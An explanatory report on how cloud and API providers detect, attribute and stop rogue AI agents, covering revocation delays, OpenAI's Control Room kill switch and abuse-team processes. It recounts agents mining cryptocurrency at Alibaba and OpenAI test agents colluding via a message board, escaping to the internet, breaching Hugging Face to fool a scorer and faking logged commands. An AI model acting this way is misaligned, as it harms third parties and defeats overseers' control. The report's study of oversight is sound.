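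This protection works only where both the application and the user's software support it. Microsoft built it first for its email, chat and document services, and it doesn't cover guest accounts. Microsoft says that without continuous evaluation, a deleted user of Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may keep access for up to an hour. Removing someone from a group can take up to a day to take effect, so Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions in urgent cases.

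Even a direct change to someone's permissions takes time to spread, because a large cloud company keeps copies of its access rules in many data centres and its servers cache the results of recent lookups. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that a change may not show until the cached information expires. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that a policy change typically takes two minutes but can take seven or longer, while a change to a group's membership can take hours. Applying a deny policy to a Google service account is therefore usually much quicker than waiting an hour for its token to expire.

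Simple API keys can also take time to stop working after they are deleted. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Aikido created keys, deleted them and kept sending requests. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports a median of about 16 minutes before the last successful request, over ten trials. The shortest delay was 8 minutes, according to TechRadar. The problem also affected keys for Gemini, Google's AI model, so an agent could have kept using its model after the customer thought it had lost access.

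Different servers stopped accepting the keys at different times. A minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5 per cent in another. Even at 5 per cent, a program that kept sending requests at Aikido's pace of three to five a second would get one through every four to seven seconds on average. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

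Because of these delays, responders shouldn't rely on a message saying that a key is gone. They can test the old key themselves and, if they control the machine, isolate it at the same time.

### What OpenAI's 35 seconds covers

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a November 2026 announcement, describes a system that can stop models across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which is the best published figure for a developer's own systems.

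*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the mechanism. Control Room gives each researcher's job an identification number linked to an approved safety case, which is a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. The job attaches this number to every request for model output. Before answering, the inference engine that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as terminated and the engine refuses further requests. Caching causes the delay, as it does in the clouds, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero.

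An advantage of this design is that the stop doesn't depend on the researcher's own code, because the engine enforces it. OpenAI chose the engine because research code changes constantly and is written by many different people, whereas all requests for model output pass through a few standard routes. Control Room also fails closed, meaning that the engines refuse every request if it becomes unavailable. An agent that knocked it offline would lose access to its own model, though a technical fault could also interrupt all of the company's research.

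The 35 seconds is a maximum. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, OpenAI measures from when Control Room receives the instruction to when the job can make no further progress. "Progress" here means model output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) notes that the job's own code keeps running after the stop. A command the model issued earlier could therefore still finish. The figure applies only to research systems. OpenAI's customers use models on separate infrastructure, which has its own means of taking a model down.

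In the formula for response time, the 35 seconds covers only execution. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, and its staff then have up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took their full time, the halt would make up about 1 per cent of the total response time of roughly an hour.

An incident in September 2026 shows that deciding whether to stop a model matters as much as being able to stop it. An internal OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its test environment. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control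 Room would have made the shutdown itself quick, but staff would still have been unsure whether to stop the run.

### What each kind of provider can see

An API provider can see the prompts an agent sends to the model, the model's outputs and the tools it asks the harness to use. A company that runs the model itself can also inspect the model's internal activity. OpenAI says that in its research systems, small detectors check this activity at every token, a short piece of text the model produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the reasoning and the full sequence of actions. This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. By November, the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

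A cloud provider that only rents out a machine often sees only how much traffic leaves, where it goes, how busy the processors are and what the customer owes. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, and contracts and privacy rules limit what the provider may inspect on a customer's disks. The provider may therefore be unable to tell a theft from a backup, whereas the API provider might be able to read the instruction that started the transfer.

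The API provider also can't see everything an agent does. It sees only what the harness sends, and a program that the agent has started can run for hours without producing another prompt. Some business customers have agreements that prevent the provider from keeping prompts, which leaves investigators with few records. The API provider can stop the model, but if the agent's server belongs to a separate cloud provider, that company has to switch it off. The cloud provider usually can't block the same API key from being used on a machine elsewhere.

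Some companies are both cloud and API providers. Amazon rents out servers and sells access to models through Bedrock, so it can stop both an agent's model and its machine when both are in Amazon's cloud.

It isn't always obvious whether the provider or the customer should lead the response. Carnegie Endowment cites a division of work proposed by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The provider leads when the problem is in a platform or service it runs, and the customer leads when the problem is in the customer's own application on it. When the problem is in the platform layer of rented infrastructure, they work together to find out whose side it came from. A rogue agent will often count as the customer's application. That would put the bookkeeping firm in charge while its staff are asleep, so it makes sense for firms to agree in advance on what a provider may do when nobody answers.

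### One agent, two providers

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent uses a closed model through one company's API, while its harness and the client files are on a second company's cloud server. At 2:00 the agent starts a single command that uploads all 200 gigabytes of client files, which will again take about four and a half hours. At 2:20 it copies its harness and keys to a third company's server. The first two companies learn of the problem at 2:30.

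If only the API provider acts and revokes the key, both copies of the harness lose the model, and neither can plan another step unless it has access to a different one. But the upload needs no more instructions, so it finishes shortly before half past six and the thief has every file.

If only the cloud company isolates the server, the upload stops after about 22.5 gigabytes, which saves nearly nine tenths of the files. The second copy of the agent keeps working because its API key is still valid. The agent may also have taken tokens for the firm's email or other cloud services. Google Cloud warns that copied tokens still work from another machine after responders cut off the original.

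If both act at 2:30, the upload stops and both copies lose the model, but the first 22.5 gigabytes have already been uploaded. The second harness is still on the third company's server, though it can do little without another model. Any copied tokens remain usable until they expire or the services that issued them block them, and a payment that the agent has already ordered may still go through, so the firm also has to contact its bank and its other services. If the API key took as long to stop working as the slowest one in Aikido's tests, the second copy would keep its model until 2:53.

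The cloud company's action is more urgent here because the damage comes from a command that is already running. If the agent were instead moving through a network, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last, cutting off the model would stop it wherever its copies were running.

The companies also see different evidence. The cloud company sees a large upload from one server but may know nothing about the model behind it. The API provider can see the same key used from two internet addresses, which suggests that the agent has copied itself and shows where the second copy is. If the API provider passes that address on, the third company can shut down a harness it might not otherwise have noticed.

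## How a provider's abuse team detects a case and decides

The two companies in the bookkeeping example learned of the theft at 2:30, half an hour after it began. In practice, somebody at each company would first have to notice the theft, believe it was happening and have the authority to cut off a paying customer. This is the job of the abuse team, which Amazon calls Trust & Safety. The same team handles spam, phishing and copyright complaints.

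### From alert to appeal

A case starts with an automatic alert or an outside report. Google Cloud sends its customers alerts about leaked keys, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing. Google also uses automated tools to look for abuse of its generative AI services. If they flag a customer, Google may log that customer's prompts to check for a violation.

Anyone can report abuse to AWS, customer or not. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* ask for the time of the activity, the internet addresses and ports at both ends, and log extracts. AWS offers no API for these reports, so a company whose software detects an attack within seconds still has to submit a form or send an email.

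The team then reviews the report and works out which customer it concerns. AWS does this partly by checking which account was using the reported address at the time, according to its *Abuse notice FAQs*. This identifies the account, but it is harder to establish whether an employee, a thief or an agent was using it, and AWS promises not to access customers' content except to run its services or comply with the law. Google's terms are more permissive, allowing its investigators to review a customer's applications and data when they suspect a violation.

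The provider then notifies the customer. AWS forwards the complaint and may block the resources involved or suspend the account if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours. Google's terms as of April 2026 also gave customers 24 hours to correct a violation. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, sets the same period for its customers in its *Abuse report obligations*.

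A day is a fair deadline for the owner of a hacked website, but it is far too long to leave a rogue agent running. The bookkeeping firm's files would be gone in four and a half hours, while the person notified was asleep.

Both clouds therefore have a faster process. AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party, so the notice and the suspension can arrive together. Google Cloud may suspend a customer immediately to protect its services or other customers, when it suspects an intruder in the account, or when the customer breaks one of the agreement's restrictions, which include a ban on violating the acceptable use policy. Because the same violation also triggers the 24-hour clause, the agreement, read literally, lets Google skip the 24 hours whenever it chooses.

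The contract doesn't slow down the abuse team at either company, because neither company has to show that the customer meant harm. AWS holds customers responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, authorised or not, so its staff can act without first deciding whether an agent has gone rogue.

Suspensions vary in scope. AWS says it tries to disable only the resource at fault. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* describe suspending a project, a user's access to Google Cloud, or a billing account. Suspending a billing account stops everything attached to it. A suspended project's programs shut down, and after nine months Google marks the project for deletion.

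A customer who appeals to Google has to explain what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and what they have done about it. In an FAQ from late 2024, Google said it answers most appeals within two business days. But one customer, who described their case in the 2026 forum post *GCP project suspended for resource hijacking*, had heard nothing for over a week and couldn't look for the leaked key because the suspension blocked access to the logs and the list of keys. AWS customers in that position can ask for their access back if they promise to fix the problem immediately.

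### How long providers take

Most measurements of abuse teams cover phishing and malware and predate today's AI agents. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) measured how long abuse lasted at individual hosting companies.

| Hosting company | Cases | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVH | 802 | 30 minutes | 2.1 days |
| Cloudflare | 3,291 | 1 hour | 2.2 days |
| Google | 211 | 6 hours | 3.6 days |
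| Amazon | 392 | 12 hours | 2.5 days |
| DigitalOcean | 387 | 1 day | 3.2 days |

The means are much longer than the medians because some cases last far longer than the rest. At Amazon, half the cases ended within 12 hours but the mean was two and a half days, so the slower half must have lasted at least four and a half days on average.

Free web hosts varied as widely. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found median removal times from 45 minutes to more than 20 hours. The longest was at Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Six services, including Firebase and WordPress, never answered the researchers' reports. Firebase did remove sites, so a reporter who gets no reply can't tell whether the host is acting. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) describes "bulletproof" hosts as seeming to ignore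 every notice.

*INFERMAL* (2025) uses a better method. It checks malicious domains from five minutes after they appear on a blocklist and continues for a month. It also records separately the domains that were reported to their registrars (the companies that sell domain names), so it's possible to test whether reporting speeds up removal. But a registrar can't switch off a server, so the study doesn't replace the 2022 figures for clouds, which may well be out of date. If those figures are still roughly right, a typical case at Amazon or Google lasts longer than all three of Palisade's hops between servers took.

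### Leaked keys

A rogue agent using a key it shouldn't have looks much like a thief using a stolen one, and thieves act quickly. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took its keys from a server and ran up $14,000 in one day by calling Claude models through Bedrock, which was at least 28,000 times the agency's usual daily spending.

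Google's customers have had similar losses. In *Appeal — GCP Project bibi-3817.. suspended after API key abuse*, an independent developer recounts exposing a Gemini key in a public web file for a few hours in April 2026. Spending rose from at most $5 a day to about $1,924 overnight. Google suspended the project, so the developer, who was the victim, lost both the money and the project.

Stolen AI keys are worth more than ordinary cloud keys to a thief who wants money quickly. The thief can resell access to a model immediately, whereas mining cryptocurrency requires starting servers, avoiding detection and waiting for the coins.

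Owners of exposed keys are slow to react. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) used nine snapshots of the web to trace working credentials exposed on websites and found that they stayed public for 12 months on average. Only about 10 per cent disappeared in the first month. Credentials for AWS and Azure, Microsoft's cloud, disappeared sooner, possibly because the providers detect and revoke them or because their owners replaced them.

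AWS's automatic restrictions on exposed keys help here, but providers don't find every exposure quickly. In *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), researchers set up 120 Amazon storage folders as bait. Nine days later, Amazon warned them about two of the folders. The experiment tested storage rather than keys and took place several years ago, so it is weak evidence of how fast Amazon finds exposed keys now.

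When a signal is clear enough for software to act on alone, the response can be almost instant. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested a gateway on Google Cloud that cut off any client logging in to a decoy server. In a single laboratory run, the gateway refused the attacker's valid token about 0.3 seconds after the login began, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The gateway could act without human review because nobody has a good reason to log in to a decoy, but abuse teams rarely get such clear evidence.

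### Ten days of banning accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an API provider's response to a large case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it attributed the group to the Chinese state. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

Humans directed this campaign, so the agents were not rogue. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but the operators chose the targets and approved each major step, such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

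Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Banning each account immediately was sensible, because waiting until the investigation was complete would have left known accounts running. But the accounts it had not yet found had plenty of time to break into systems and extract data. Anthropic estimated that Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract data from a database. The operators needed only minutes to approve each stage.

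The attackers were detected late because they divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude that they worked for security companies testing defences. The sustained volume of activity eventually exposed them. Rogue agents could delay detection in the same way. An API provider that judges one prompt at a time would miss such a campaign, so it has to look for patterns across sessions and accounts.

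### A mining agent at Alibaba

In the second case, the agent really was rogue. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from their training servers. The violations included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

The team first treated the firewall violations as an ordinary security incident, suspecting a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining and, in one instance, opened a hidden connection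 from an Alibaba server to an outside address. No one had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

The firewall detected the problem, but identifying its source required the training records. A cloud provider without those records could still have stopped the mining temporarily by isolating the servers, but the next training run might have started it again.

It was also lucky that the activity was mining, which cloud providers have spent years looking for because thieves use stolen accounts to do it. Google's terms ban mining without written approval. A rogue agent that uses permitted services in a forbidden way is harder to catch. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI agents that passed messages to one another through a software repository meant for downloads. A list of approved destinations would not have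 exposed them, because the repository was on it, but a rule making the repository read-only for them might have.

### The $6,531 bill

The third agent belonged to a paying customer, and its actions looked like ordinary purchases. On May 9, 2026, it asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Its operator wanted an index of the network and had given the agent full access to an AWS account.

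*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the hobbyists' chat. They noticed the agent's request at 8:47 that morning, and by 10:24 one of them was worried that it was going to scan everyone's machines. Their messages were a better guide to what the agent was doing than Amazon's billing system was.

The agent chose five large servers for the job, each with 48 virtual processors, and load balancers to distribute the traffic. It then applied its setup file repeatedly, duplicating the whole arrangement each time. The hobbyists estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator found out a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30.

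Amazon's budget alerts couldn't have prevented this, because the billing data they use can be up to 24 hours old, but its activity log records server launches within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends alerts for launches of large servers and rules that stop an agent's account from launching them. Both have to be in place before the agent starts.

Whether this agent was rogue is debatable. The operator had authorised the scan and the use of the account, but surely not the bill. From Amazon's side, the account's owner had supplied the credentials, the servers were ordinary products and the charge went through. An abuse team that suspended every customer who suddenly rented five large servers would mostly suspend customers who were launching products.

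### Why an agent is hard to judge

Abuse teams usually rely on complaints from victims. A bank reports the phishing page that imitates it, and a company reports the address attacking its servers. A rogue agent may not have harmed anyone yet, or its victim may not know. In the espionage case, for example, Anthropic notified the targets. At the bookkeeping firm, the clients have the most reason to complain, but they won't hear of the theft for days.

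Without a complaint, the team has to rely on its own detectors, which is difficult because rogue agents are rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million active accounts, and ten of them contain a rogue agent on a given day. Its detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other accounts. The team receives nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent are correct. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 252 hours, or a day's work for 32 people.

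A stricter detector might catch only five of the ten and wrongly flag one account in 100,000. That leaves about 15 alerts, a third of them correct, which one person can check in under four hours. The other five agents keep running until somebody complains. (All these numbers are invented, but any detector of rare events forces a similar choice.)

Even when an alert is correct, the customer may be innocent, like the bookkeeping firm, and able to help the investigation. If the customer is a criminal, though, a call would warn them, so it makes sense to isolate the server before calling.

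OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after missing alerts about its own agents. The rule is easier to apply to research jobs than to a cloud company's customers, because when OpenAI pauses a research job by mistake, it delays its own staff rather than customers.

### What suspension costs the provider

Legal liability gives cloud companies little reason either to act or to hold back. AWS's customer agreement excludes liability for making the service unavailable, and it limits what AWS owes for most other claims to the customer's fees from the previous 12 months. For the agency paying $15 a month, that is at most $180. Someone the agent attacked hasn't signed the agreement and could still sue AWS, but the agreement makes customers cover AWS's losses from outside claims over their use of the service, so AWS would try to recover the money from its customer.

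The commercial reasons are stronger, but some favour stopping a runaway agent and others favour letting it run. The agent brings in revenue while it runs, though the provider may not collect all of it. Amazon eventually cut the DN42 operator's bill by about 71 per cent, to $1,894. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Google gave itself a new power in September to suspend customers it judges unlikely to pay. Providers also have their own networks and other customers to protect, and large ones do not want to be known as bulletproof hosts.

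However, customers choose a cloud because they expect it to keep their systems running. In 2018, Google suspended without warning a system that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and many solar plants in eight countries. The customer complained publicly. According to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*, Google responded with changes meant to prevent sudden suspensions. Mistaken suspensions harm customers, but delaying suspensions also gives any rogue agent in a large customer's account more time to operate.

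Large customers have another advantage. AWS also sends their abuse notices to its account managers, who help them respond, while a small firm gets only an email. An account manager could speed up the response, because they may know whom to call at night. But they also have a reason to argue against suspension, so the abuse team may hesitate longest to suspend the accounts with the most computing power.

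Automatic detectors run around the clock, but the companies promise much less about how quickly their staff will respond. AWS gives no time limit for resolving a report. Google measures its response time for appeals in business days, so a customer who appeals on Friday evening may wait until Tuesday. These policies concern reports and appeals, and emergency staff may well be on duty all night. But an alert at 2:30 a.m. helps the bookkeeping firm only if the person who reads it is allowed to isolate a customer's server without waiting for a manager's approval.

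## Who stopped the agents in the incidents of 2026

On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI alerted staff to agents scanning the company's research network. The on-call responders traced the scanning to a test of the models' hacking skills. They also found that the agents were leaving messages for one another on an internal server and using it to reach other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face.

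Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from the technical report it published in August. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and the research group Redwood Research, examining what the agents had done. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts and could redact non-public information. It excluded its own response from the investigation, so the dates of its alerts and shutdowns come mostly from OpenAI's own account.

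### Two months of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran it with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal server running Artifactory. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass.

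On May 12, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the Artifactory server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the agents began using the server as a message board. On May 26, agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the agents kept using the message board.

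Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26, and the alert came the next day. The responders let the test continue, and the agents kept their access for another week, until their activity overloaded the server late on July 4. On July 5, responders discovered how much control the agents had, took the server offline, and revoked the agents' credentials.

A rebuilt server went online early on July 6, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Responders had found the agents' message board on June 27, but the leaders of the incident response still didn't understand that the agents had been using it to cooperate. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again.

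OpenAI had already stopped the agents once, within hours of understanding the problem. It then restarted the tests without knowing how the agents had been working together. A stricter condition for restarting would probably have helped more than a faster shutdown.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. By Wijk and colleagues' count, about 1,200 of them used a new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

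The agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11 and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which covers about 17,600 actions by the agents. Of these, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. The last action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

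That makes Hugging Face the first responder to the break-in, but it was also lucky, because the attacker was already much weaker by the time Hugging Face shut it out. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the outside researchers identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then. An agent that didn't depend on a test run might have kept going at full pace.

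Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access to Artifactory, using secrets that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, which was just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Over the next few hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool itself, and took control of the machine underneath the server. At 17:37, responders began stopping the tests. (OpenAI dates its first containment to July 20, but its own table of events puts this step on July 19.)

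Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 folders the agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, because an attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attacker.

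OpenAI announced this on July 21. By July 23 it had shut down the workloads using that family of models and locked the weights, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On July 29 it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been handling a little traffic.

### Where the time went

The table divides the response time into its five parts. OpenAI's detection time starts on July 8, when the agents reached the internet, and Hugging Face's starts on July 11.

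| Part | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11.5 days | About two days | No published time |
| Attribution | Under six hours to trace the alert to the test, about a day to connect it to Hugging Face | About a week, with the answer coming from OpenAI | Modal could identify its customer, but not necessarily the visitor |
| Decision | Within five and a half hours of the alert | No separate time published | No published decision |
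| Execution | Many steps within 13 hours of the alert, the whole model family by July 23 | Network access cut by 14:14 UTC on July 13 | No published time |
| Verification | At least until July 29 | Still under way on July 16 | Modal later said its platform had not been breached |

OpenAI began shutting down the tests about 281 hours after the agents reached the internet. Only five and a half of those hours, or 2 per cent, came after the alert at 12:03 on July 19. An immediate shutdown would have come six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, but it would still have helped, because the agents did much of their damage inside OpenAI during those five and a half hours.

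OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice the agents if they had not attacked its own servers. That attack triggered the July 19 alert, and OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only during the investigation that followed. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company's monitoring never warned the researchers running the test.

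Slow detection is only part of the explanation. Counting from June 26, when agents first took over Artifactory, OpenAI detected them within about a day and traced them to the right test. The responders then made the wrong decision, which better sensors would not have prevented.

At Hugging Face, too, several security systems produced warnings during the attack, but none triggered an urgent alert to staff. Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the software had combined the warnings into one clear signal but failed to mark it as critical and page the on-call team. The agents first ran commands on a Saturday, and somebody would have had to act before early Sunday morning to keep them from getting administrator access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

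The day of the week may have mattered at OpenAI as well, since the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends. Neither company blames weekend staffing, but agents keep running on weekends, when the people who respond to them are often off work.

After the attack, Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had taken. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters kept them from processing the attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. If Hugging Face had relied on that search, it might have left many stolen credentials working.

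### What Modal could have done

Modal rents out computing power. One of its customers had published a service that let anyone on the internet run programs in the customer's container, an isolated environment on Modal's machines. The agents found the service and used the container as their base. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face describing the container as the agents' control, staging and exit point for the whole campaign.

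The agents were running commands in the Modal container by 04:01 UTC on July 9 according to Hugging Face, or by 08:30 according to OpenAI. Either way, Modal had almost two days to act before the agents got into Hugging Face. If Modal had closed the container on July 9, the agents would have lost their base. No other outside company in the published accounts had a chance to disrupt the attack so much so early.

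Closing the container would have delayed the agents, but they would probably have found another. They passed commands and results through more than a hundred single-use web addresses, text-sharing sites and public datasets on Hugging Face itself, and switched channels whenever someone blocked one. Hugging Face could have used the delay only if somebody had warned it.

Modal also had little obvious reason for alarm, because customers pay it to run code, often code that strangers have submitted, and this container was doing that. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the service open to anyone and that nobody had breached Modal's platform (quoted in Willison, 2026). The customer could have prevented this use of the container by requiring a password. Modal could scan for customers' services that run code for anonymous visitors and restrict them by default,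 without needing to recognise a rogue agent.

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the container and based its reconstruction on them. If Modal had deleted the container at the first sign of the intrusion, investigators might have lost their best evidence.

### What an emergency power could have changed

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by the time it published its disclosure on July 16. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, cites people familiar with the investigation who say the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed it. The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

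Neither company's account of how the attack ended mentions a government order. Britain's AI Security Institute was investigating the agents' behaviour after OpenAI's announcement, according to Fakti.bg's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says its a wake-up call*, but by then the agents were out of Hugging Face's systems.

Even a government with full emergency powers would not have known to act in May or June, because only OpenAI knew about the agents. Officials could have learned more if OpenAI had been required to report incidents. But OpenAI's responders judged on June 27 that the test could continue, so a requirement to report only serious incidents might not have applied.

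The best opportunity for a regulator came between July 5 and July 7. OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its servers, and on July 6 it reported the weakness they had used to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. If a regulator had received a similar report, it could have told OpenAI to keep the tests switched off. A rule could have required tests to stay off after such a takeover until an independent reviewer agreed to restart them. That would have delayed a test, but officials wouldn't have needed to understand the message board first, which they would probably not have managed in two days when OpenAI's own leaders had missed it.

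From July 8 to July 13, an order could have prevented the break-in, but no official had any reason to issue one. The company under attack didn't realise what was happening for most of that time.

By July 16, the police had a report of an attack by AI agents, but nobody knew who owned the agents, so the police couldn't order the owner to stop. Ordering every AI company to shut down would have been absurd. Without any emergency power, the police could have asked the large developers to check whether the internet addresses in Hugging Face's evidence were theirs. That evidence included the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, though neither company says when Hugging Face found it. An answer by July 18 might have prevented the attack inside OpenAI the next day, but it would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

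A government order would have been easiest to justify after OpenAI's announcement on July 21, because officials then knew which company and models to name. OpenAI took two more days to shut down the model family's workloads, so an immediate order might have saved a day or so. But it wouldn't have revealed the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked until July 29.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed after the intrusion, would create a power to overrule an owner that refuses to stop its agents. The intrusion is weak evidence that this power is needed, because OpenAI never refused to stop its agents. It is better evidence of the need for early reporting and outside control over restarts.

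### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's remedy is its 30-minute rule, under which staff pause an activity unless they can prove that an alert is false. The rule covers the most severe alerts, which page people at any hour and include those about an agent breaching a critical security boundary. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

In June, the responders let the test continue because they treated the alert as true but harmless. The new rule makes no exception for such alerts. To let the test continue, the responders would need proof that the alert was false, which they could not have had because the agents really were scanning the network. Much still depends on which alerts count as severe, and a port scan might not.

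The rule's first test was discouraging. In September, after OpenAI had published the rule, an internal OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot. The run continued for about two and a half hours, five times the limit, while staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. OpenAI may not have classed that alert as severe, but the rule is supposed to resolve such uncertainty among staff.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, which means no later than about 04:38 UTC on July 10. If the team had taken thirty minutes to decide, there would still have been plenty of time to protect Hugging Face. But the agents had entered the container at Modal on July 9, so the page might have come too late to protect Modal's customer.

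The claim is plausible for these agents, because the monitoring covers their reasoning, where they discussed their plans openly. They were less honest about their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked some of the recorded commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each side checked. Monitoring the agents' reasoning as well as their commands is safer, since the researchers saw little interest among the agents in falsifying their reasoning.

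### Who noticed the other incidents

Outsiders discovered several other actions by OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs in September that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts as early as May 13, nearly four months before. They had used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for a way in. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used a stolen credential on May 13, but other researchers thought the probing went beyond what it had described. Nobody found evidence that the attempt had succeeded.

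The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found malicious activity at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised only after the group's discovery that their agents were responsible. Outside researchers also linked the agents to activity on a disused German wiki. OpenAI had therefore not identified everything its agents had done, even after it had shut down the models and published its report.

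Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. It could have, but only if someone had also stopped the agents. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May and the message board in June, but the tests continued.

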